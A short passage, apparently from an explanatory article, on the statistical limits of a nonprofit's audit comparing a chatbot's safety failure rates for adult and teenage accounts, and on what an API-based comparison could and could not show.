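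With volunteers and 50 new accounts for each age group, each used for one conversation, the audit could reliably detect only a very large gap in failure rates, such as 10% against 33%. If the chatbot failed in 10% of adult conversations and 16% of teenage ones, the results would be compatible with a true failure rate for teenagers anywhere from 7 points lower to 19 points higher than for adults. The nonprofit could publish the failures it found and ask the company to fix them, but it couldn't claim that the chatbot treated the two age groups equally.

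Almost anyone who already has scripts could afford the API comparison. On its own, it could show how the model responds when told that a user is 15, but not whether a 15-year-old's account is safe.
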